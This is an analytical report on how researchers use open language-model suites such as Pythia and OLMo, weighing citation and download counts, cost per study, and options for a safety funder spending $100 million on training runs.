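Citation counts for the open models' papers vary widely between indexes. UPDF AI, a website that summarises papers, listed 1,679 citations of the Pythia paper by Biderman and colleagues in April 2026, while another index, Awesome LLM Papers, listed 101 in August 2025. Eight months of new papers can't explain most of that gap, so the two sites must be searching very different collections. Scopus, a database of academic publications, listed 37 citations of *OLMo*, the paper on the first OLMo models, in May 2026. Scopus probably misses many preprints, so that figure can't be compared with either count for Pythia.

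A paper can also cite a model without running it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) cites Olmo 3 in a study of download statistics, which required no experiments on the model.

### What downloads count

Most researchers get open models from Hugging Face. According to its *Models Download Stats*, every request for certain small files, usually a settings file called config.json, counts as a download. Requests for information about a file count even if the file isn't fetched, so a program can add to the total each time it checks whether its saved copy is current.

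The Pythia figures show signs of this. Mixpeek's *pythia-160m* page listed 2.3 million downloads a month in July 2026. Lambert and Brand put the model's all-time total at 13.4 million on 23 May. At the July rate, it would reach that total in less than six months, but the model is more than three years old. Other sizes are downloaded far less often. In late July, EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* page showed 526,447 downloads for the previous month, and its *Pythia-12B* page showed 133,722. In August, its *Pythia-6.9B* page showed 56,764.

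Automated downloads are the most likely reason for the 160M model's lead. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads the similarly small OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. Downloads of EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, one of the PolyPythias reruns, may be a better guide to research use, because few people outside research would want that model. It was downloaded 21,831 times in a month, about 1% as often as the main 160M model.

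Longpre and colleagues correct for automated downloads by counting at most one download per user per day and, in some analyses, ignoring downloads made more than a year after a model's release. The one-year limit suits commercial models, which newer versions soon replace, but it would exclude every download of Pythia since early 2024.

Download counts can also be too low. A computing cluster at the University of Massachusetts keeps a shared copy of eight Pythia models, downloaded in April 2025, and asks its users to cite Biderman and colleagues. Any number of people can use that copy without adding to the count. Lambert and Brand still trust downloads for broad trends, because downloads rise and fall with other signs of use. The signs agree less well for single models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.36 between a model's downloads and its "likes" from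 users.

Ai2's download totals cover much more than Olmo. GeekWire reported that when Ali Farhadi left in March 2026, he cited more than 33 million downloads of over 300 models and other releases. By August, Ai2 (2026) was reporting more than 50 million downloads of models and datasets combined since spring 2024. Its Hugging Face page then held over 900 models and 1,200 datasets, including models for controlling robots and observing the Earth. The total also mixes units, because Hugging Face counts all the dataset files one user fetches within five minutes as a single download (*Datasets Download Stats*). Lambert and Brand counted 14.8 million downloads of Ai2's language models alone between August 2025 and 27 March 2026.

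Downloads are harder to estimate for LLM360 and Apertus, because neither had a model among the ten most downloaded of its size in Lambert and Brand's May lists. If Lambert and Brand considered every model, Apertus 70B had fewer than 3.4 million downloads, while the 7B and 8B models from the two projects could have had up to 30.2 million.

### Which papers ran the models

Seven papers from 2026 give a rough idea of how researchers use these suites. The sample is small, and it favours Pythia because five of the papers came from a search for Pythia by name. The other two are the skill-order and readout studies.

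Both studies needed checkpoints. Liu and colleagues took theirs from Pythia, Olmo and LLM360 models, and *Learning to Read Out* used Pythia and OLMo 2 7B. The readout study also needed Pythia's data, because the team trained its own small models on the first 10 billion tokens in the original order.

Two more papers needed only final weights. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tested the finished Pythia 160M and 410M alongside GPT-2 XL. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examined seven models, including Pythia-12B and OLMo 2 13B. The models came from well-known open-weight families, and each was the largest recent one in its family that fitted on one GPU. Without Pythia, the paper would have covered six models and would probably have been much the same.

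The remaining three don't clearly add to the count. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) cites Pythia, but that doesn't establish that the team ran it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) is a guide that describes Pythia as an option. It also credits the project with creating the blueprint for later open models, an influence that counting papers wouldn't measure. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews other people's experiments.

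At least four of the seven ran Pythia, three ran OLMo 2, one ran LLM360's models, and none is known to have run Apertus. Two of the four that ran Pythia needed checkpoints, and one of those two also needed the training data.

Four papers from 2025 show a similar split, with two using checkpoints and two not needing them. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), on how models handle ambiguous words, used 20 checkpoints of most Pythia models and all 154 checkpoints of the smallest. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used checkpoints and repeated seeds from several suites, 1,418 saved models in all. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on the finished Pythia 6.9B and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. For its artificial tasks, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025)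 chose Pythia because the models share a design and a data order, so a controlled suite can be useful even to researchers who don't need its checkpoints.

At least four of the eight papers that ran Pythia depended on its checkpoints. Even if the sample were random, four in eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 84%.

Counting papers that load the models doesn't measure how often people reuse the recipe. *Deep Ignorance* used the architecture of Pythia-6.9B but trained new weights. In *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained the 160M model to get more early checkpoints, saving one every ten updates at first. From update 2,000 on, their copy's loss stayed within 0.056 of the original's.

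### How much of it is safety research

The eight papers study grammar, word meanings, the order in which skills appear and how networks store information. None tests a safety problem such as deception, misuse or resistance to oversight. Some of this work may help safety researchers later, and a technical AI safety grant supported one author of the skill-order study. But most of the research using the open models looks like general machine learning and linguistics. If the eight papers were a random sample, the true share of safety papers could still be as high as about 30%.

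A search for safety topics would find more studies. Goodfire traced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 to preference data, and the alignment pretraining team used Olmo 3's post-training data. These studies relied more on open data than on pretraining checkpoints, so a funder who counted only checkpoint use would undervalue them.

There is no public example of a company or regulator changing a safety decision because of a finding made on one of these suites. The outside studies that Ai2 highlighted in July don't include one. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on it for a claim about data filtering, but that report advises policymakers and doesn't set policy. Companies may also act on open research without saying so, in which case public examples would understate its influence.

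### What Pythia cost per study

The suite's eight sizes add up to 24.5 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained each size on 300 billion tokens for each of two versions of the Pile:

2 × 6 × 24.5 billion × 300 billion ≈ 8.8 × 10²² operations

On A100s running at 30% of their peak of 312 trillion operations per second, that takes about 262,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $470,000 at the August 2026 rental price of $1.79 an hour. EleutherAI trained the suite twice because the first version had inconsistent settings, so the computing comes to about $940,000. The staff figure is a guess, but five person-years at $200,000 each would bring the total to roughly $2 million at today's prices.

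The cost of each study that would not otherwise have happened is

cost per extra study = C / (N · u · (1 − r))

where C is the cost of the suite, N the number of citing papers, u the share of them that ran the models, and r the share of those that researchers would have carried out on another model. With C at $2 million, N at 1,679 and u at a quarter, Pythia supported about 420 studies at $4,800 each. If half would have been done anyway, the cost doubles to $9,500. The sample suggests a higher u, but a search by name tends to find papers that discuss Pythia at length.

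| Assumption | Studies | Cost per study | Cost per extra study if half would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of citing papers ran Pythia | 420 | $4,800 | $9,500 |
| Four in seven did | 960 | $2,100 | $4,200 |
| One in ten did | 168 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| A quarter did, counting only safety studies (assumed to be one in ten of these) | 42 | $48,000 | $95,000 |

These figures include only the cost of the models, not the researchers' own time and computing. They also give the same weight to a student project and an important discovery. Even so, $95,000 for an extra safety study would be respectable, and the figure will fall as long as people keep using Pythia.

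The share of studies that would have happened anyway could be higher or lower than the half assumed here. Researchers tend to use whatever is familiar. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, which covers work on syntax up to July 2025, a single model, BERT, accounts for 30% of all results, probably in part because it was released early. Many people who used Pythia's final weights would have used GPT-2 or Llama instead. Those who needed 154 checkpoints had few alternatives in 2023, but they would have more today. A new suite that closely resembled Pythia or Olmicro might have an r of 90%. At Pythia's cost and level of use, each extra study of any kind would then cost $48,000, and each extra safety study would cost $480,000.

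A larger model costs more, so it must lead to more studies to match Pythia's $9,500 per extra study. Olmo 3, with an estimated full cost of $26 million to $55 million, would have to lead to between 2,700 and 5,800 extra studies. It doesn't need to match that figure if researchers can use it to answer questions that they can't answer with small models, but then the funder should judge it on those questions.

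### A measure to write into a grant

A safety funder could ask for the number of extra safety studies each year. A study would count if it addressed a safety question and used something that no earlier free release offered. Each year, the funder would draw 200 papers at random from all those that cite the release or mention it by name, and pay two people to read each paper independently. The readers would record:

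1. which parts of the release the experiments used (none, final weights, checkpoints, data or recipe)
2. which existing model could have served instead, if any
3. whether the question concerns safety, by a definition agreed before the grant begins.

At half an hour per paper, this takes 200 hours. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to describe models, and at that rate the work would cost $5,000. Readers who can judge machine learning experiments may cost twice that. Adding 40 hours of a senior researcher's time at $100 an hour to settle disagreements brings the total to $9,000 to $14,000 a year. Over three years, that is about 1% to 2% of the cost of a suite like Pythia.

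The margin of error for a share p in a sample of n papers is

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

so if 10% of the papers qualify, the estimate is accurate to about four percentage points. The funder should hire the readers, because the grantee has an interest in the result. It could also ask the papers' authors what they would have done without the model, though many will be inclined to flatter a project they depend on.

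Safety decisions are rare enough to list one by one. The grantee would name each decision and the finding behind it, and someone at the organisation that made it would confirm the link in writing. This would take a few hours a year, and the list may stay empty for a long time.

Download records can supplement this, but they don't show who used a checkpoint. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* gives organisations on its paid plans a daily download count for each model. An add-on available on its most expensive plan logs every request with an anonymised user code, which would let a grantee remove repeat visits. Neither record shows which branch of a model's page someone downloaded from, and EleutherAI stores Pythia's checkpoints as branches. A grantee could solve this by giving the main checkpoints their own pages. It could also give its checkpoints a separate reference for other researchers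 to cite, as Dahiya and Blondin did.

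## What a large safety grant would buy

The number of extra safety studies a grant would make possible depends on what the funder chooses to build. For example, $100 million could pay for about 60 repeated experiments on small models, or for one model in the class of K2 Horizon.

### How $100 million compares with safety budgets

In 2024, $100 million would have been more than half of what the largest safety funder committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. That funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million that year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August.

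| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20 million to $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) is the source of all these figures except Coefficient's, and it describes many of them as best guesses. The Longview estimate, for example, assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, with some money counted twice, so $100 million would be roughly 6% of that.

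The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, has £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

Safety funders have spent far less on training experiments. Two founders of Geodesic Research, the group behind much of the alignment pretraining study, received $210,000 from Open Philanthropy and $124,660 from the UK institute before they set it up. The institute later gave the group H100 time worth about $500,000. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,557,000 for Timaeus, which studies how training data and network design shape a model's behaviour. A further $1,443,540 went to a computing cluster for academic safety researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios*. These awards total less than $4 million, and the last two weren't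 meant to produce an open model. Coefficient has since agreed to give Geodesic a larger grant, but the group hasn't published the amount.

### Four programmes at the same price

The estimates below use $3 per H100-hour and $300,000 per person per year, the midpoints of the ranges used for Olmo 3. Geodesic's budget of about $330,000 for three researchers over six months is about $220,000 per researcher per year, so $300,000 is enough to hire more senior engineers. The estimate for each programme also includes $10 million for evaluation, storage and administration. The last column is a judgement based on how long researchers have used earlier models.

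| Programme | People and time | What $100 million buys | How long the models stay useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small suites with repeated seeds | 30 people for five years | About 60 experiments at 1B, with 34 runs each | Five years or more |
| Matched safety variants at 7B | 25 people for five years | 30 experiments with six short runs each, plus eight full-length pairs | Three to five years |
| Full development at 32B | 30 people for two years | Two model families like Olmo 3, plus three repeat runs | One to two years as strong models, longer for their checkpoints |
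| One near-frontier model | 40 people for 18 months | One model like K2 Horizon's flagship and one altered copy | About six months near the best open models, longer for their checkpoints |

**Small suites.** Thirty people would cost $45 million over five years. Each experiment would use 17 seeds per arm, enough to detect a two-point difference even in noisy scores. At the roughly 7,000 GPU-hours per run implied by DataDecide's total, one experiment costs

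34 × 7,000 × $3 ≈ $714,000

and 60 of them cost $43 million. The programme could test which kinds of text produce a habit and how often the habit returns with another seed. But if each run took only the theoretical 500 hours, all 60 experiments would need just $3 million of computing, and the team would struggle to spend its budget. It might also run out of good questions, since many dangerous behaviours don't appear in a 1B model.

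**Matched variants at 7B.** A run as long as those in *Deep Ignorance* takes up to 20,000 GPU-hours, or $60,000, so an experiment with two arms and three seeds per arm would cost up to $360,000. The computing contract for *Deep Ignorance* was worth about three and a half times the estimated cost of its released runs, so a safer budget is $1.26 million per experiment, or $38 million for 30 experiments. Eight pairs of models trained for as long as Olmo 3 7B would add $14 million, including a quarter for failures. Staff would cost $37.5 million.

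With three seeds per arm, the team could reliably detect only differences of about three standard deviations or more. That is probably enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the alignment pretraining study, but it would miss subtle ones. The team could test data filters for subjects other than biology, or find out whether planted documents still affect a model after reinforcement learning. It could also train the 32B pair proposed earlier for testing filters. Because the team could reuse a published recipe, that pair would cost about $440,000 before any margin for failures.

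The main reason to doubt this programme is that Geodesic Research, the group best placed to run it, now describes itself as "moving away from full pretraining runs". It found that mid-training could serve the same purpose, which lets it start from larger free models, mostly Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. Frontier companies also told the group that they could adopt a mid-training method more easily than one that required them to repeat pretraining. A new 7B team would therefore need to concentrate on questions that mid-training can't answer, mainly what happens when a model is never trained on some kind of text.

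**Development at 32B.** One cycle like Olmo 3's would cost about $39 million: $25 million for the measured GPU-hours, $5 million for synthetic data and $9 million for staff. Two cycles would leave about $12 million, enough to repeat the 32B pretraining three times with some money left over. Researchers could study how training for reasoning changes a model whose earlier training they know, and whether effects found at 7B also appear at 32B.

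Most of this money would go to the search for a better recipe. That search is useful to people who build models, but a safety funder would fund it mainly to make the later experiments possible. Ai2 already has government and Nvidia money for such work, so a second team could duplicate it. One failed cycle would also use up more than a third of the grant.

**One near-frontier model** would cost about $10 million for the final run, $44 million for development experiments, $3 million for synthetic data and $18 million for 60 person-years of staff. Another $10 million would pay for a copy with one ingredient changed, leaving a reserve of around $6 million. Researchers could use the pair to study evaluation awareness and deception in a capable agent, but each version would be trained with only one random seed, so only a large difference between them would be convincing.

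Even this sum wouldn't pay for a leading open model. Assuming the same proportion of development work, a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about $127 million in computing alone, and later open-weight models have already surpassed Kimi K2.5. If the project did catch up with the leading models, the funder would face questions about misuse that smaller models don't raise.

### Who wants large open models

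Nathan Lambert leads the best-known campaign for American open models. In *Towards American Truly Open Models* (2025), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argued that the United States needs at least one laboratory training open models on 10,000 or more leading GPUs. A later version of the appeal on The ATOM Project website calls for several such laboratories. Lambert thinks teams of fifty to a few hundred people usually build the best models. He also wants the training data and intermediate checkpoints published, and he lists philanthropies, companies and government agencies as possible funders.

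His reasons are mostly about keeping American research ahead of China's. He argues that splitting the money among many smaller projects wouldn't produce leading models, which is probably right, but a safety funder may not need one. The 60 small experiments wouldn't help American competitiveness, but they could answer more questions about how training affects behaviour.

The ATOM plan would also cost far more than $100 million. Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 advanced GPUs would cost at least that much, according to a press report quoted by Slashdot. At $3 an hour, renting them would cost

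10,000 × 8,760 × $3 ≈ $263 million a year

so $100 million would last about four and a half months.

Lambert's own figures only partly support the case for large models. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads, although automated requests inflate the counts for small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did unusually well, at roughly 17 to 20 times the target they set for models of that size. People evidently want large American models, but companies released both without philanthropic help.

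More companies are now trying to build open models. Reflection AI has raised over $2 billion, twenty times the grant considered here, and plans to release its first open model this year, according to Mint. Nvidia has made large investments in Reflection and several of its competitors. In July the US Energy Department joined Arcee in building a model for scientific research. Private funding is uneven, however. Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee, says he repeatedly heard others refuse to back it because its success might hurt their investments in Anthropic or OpenAI. These companies are also more likely to release strong open-weight models than matched training runs, so a philanthropic grant would add more by paying for matched runs.

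Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, raised the question with GeekWire of whether philanthropy should try to keep pace. His question carries some weight because Ai2 had already trained several generations of open models by then. It applies to the competition to build ever larger models, and Ai2 has gone on training smaller ones.

Safety grantmakers look first at who will do the work. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for people who want to found safety organisations, calls talent "the most important constraint to impact". In line with that view, its recent large grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Coefficient also encourages strong grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, so it doesn't object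 to expensive experiments, but it wants to choose the team first and let the team decide how much computing it needs.

### Whether the ability to spend quickly is an advantage

Safety donors may soon have much more money than they can easily give away. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the planned Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings will create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would release nearly $40 billion for all causes. But few people are available to choose the grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by Coefficient staff, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, possibly more than $100 million. When Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually goes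 unspent for another year.

This makes a training run attractive. A single decision can commit $100 million, while one grantmaker could need one to three years to make ordinary grants of the same total value. Delay also matters because organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years.

The saving still has to make up for any difference in value. Let v be the good a training run does per dollar, compared with the grants the money would otherwise fund later. If money loses a fraction d of its value for each year it waits, and it would wait t years, the run is the better choice only when

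v > (1 − d)ᵗ

If d is 20% and the wait is one year, the run must be at least 80% as good per dollar as the later grants. A run half as good would make sense only if the money would otherwise sit unused for more than three years. How much money a run can use doesn't affect this comparison.

A funder could also spend the money on other safety research. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project's first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would cost at most £41 million (around $55 million), since each grant was capped at £1 million. Some of them may have been weak, but a funder could review them again with little effort. Grantmaking can also be fast. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up a safety institute.

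One reader of the recruitment post named five safety organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient hadn't given it to them. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some organisations could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient's other grants would. In other cases, the grantmaker said, Coefficient's staff had no time to investigate, or the organisation wanted a wider mix of funders. The first reason applies equally to a training run, because producing some useful research doesn't justify spending $100 million if other grants would produce more.

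A better argument for large runs is the shortage of people. The near-frontier model would take about 60 person-years, compared with 150 for the small suites. If money is plentiful and researchers are scarce, a funder should be willing to spend heavily on computing to get more from each researcher. This supports generous computing budgets for good research teams, but it doesn't show that one large model is the best way to spend them. Engineers who can train a 375B model are much rarer than people who can run 1B experiments, and companies like Microsoft compete for them. The 60 person-years also exclude the work of studying the model after its release.

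### Sharing the cost with governments and chip makers

Public supercomputers could supply much of the computing, which accounts for about half of the 7B programme's budget. A British call for proposals offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, according to Startup Networks' *AIRR compute opportunity AI open access*. At $3 per GPU-hour, the largest award would be worth $4.2 million and could cover about 70 of the short 7B runs.

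The award included no cash, and teams had to use it within six or twelve months. The priorities were scientific fields such as materials, fusion and medicine, so a safety project would have had to fit its proposal to one of them. Safety teams also compete with companies for the machine. The government's Sovereign AI fund gives start-ups up to a million GPU-hours each on it, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Amazon has offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in cloud credits, Business News Wales reports, but many projects have to share them.

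Donated computing is most useful when someone else pays the staff. When Geodesic Research asked donors for $450,000 to cover six months of salaries, it already had H100 time from the UK institute and wrote that "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck". A philanthropic funder could pay the 25 people on the 7B team while governments supplied the processors. If public awards covered all the computing, the programme would cost the funder less than $50 million instead of $100 million. The team would need a reserve to finish an experiment if an award ended early.

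It is harder to join a larger project such as OMAI, which Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation already fund. A safety funder that added $10 million to the general budget would have little influence over a programme meant to serve science, and might pay for work that would have happened anyway. It would do better to fund a specific addition, such as a second run with a different random seed or a copy of the model trained without one class of documents.

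### Paying an existing lab for controlled variants

A lab that has just trained a model already has the data, code and staff needed to train it again with a change. A funder who orders a variant at that point avoids most of the development cost.

At $3 per GPU-hour, one pass of mid-training on Olmo 3 32B costs about $43,500, and repeating the full pretraining of the 7B model costs about $700,000. Twenty mid-training variants, one 7B repeat and two engineers for a year would cost about $2.2 million, not counting evaluation and failed runs. A new team would need more than a year just to hire its engineers and get its software working.

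The contract should let outside researchers choose what to change and write the tests before training begins, because a lab that makes these choices itself has a reason to pick changes that make its models look good. It should also require the lab to publish every checkpoint, including those from experiments that find no effect. The lab may also treat the work as a distraction from its next release, which is a serious risk at Ai2 after its recent departures. Splitting the orders between two labs would reduce that risk and show whether a result holds under a second training recipe.

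A company that won't release its main training data might still agree to train a pair of small models on publishable data, using its current methods. This would give researchers a controlled experiment closer to commercial practice than most academic work.

### Staged grants and when to stop

A funder could commit less than the full $100 million at the start. Coefficient's call for founders has three levels of funding: $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months, and $20 million to more than $200 million for organisations ready to expand. A programme of matched training runs fits these levels well.

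1. With the first $2 million, the team would test several ideas in 1B models or by mid-training free weights. It would go on to pretraining only if an effect clearly exceeded the variation between seeds and the question required control over what the model had never seen.
2. With up to $20 million more, it would train matched 7B models. The funder would stop if another group couldn't reproduce the main results, or if almost nobody outside the team used the models for safety research.
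3. Only then would it pay for pairs at 32B or above, where the first results had given a specific reason to expect that size to matter.

If the programme stopped after the second stage, the funder would have spent at most $22 million. These rules would sometimes reject a good idea, because some behaviours appear only in larger models. The team could ask for an exception by first showing the behaviour in a large open-weight model, which requires no pretraining.

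Paying the grant in stages is harder for a near-frontier model because the team must reserve a cluster and recruit engineers long before the final run. The funder can still withhold the money for that run until the small experiments are finished. It should agree in writing beforehand to cancel if the lead engineers leave, if a new free model makes the planned experiments possible without a new run, or if development costs exceed a fixed limit. Otherwise, after $44 million had been spent on development, the funder would find it hard to refuse another $10 million, even if the finished model no longer had a clear use.
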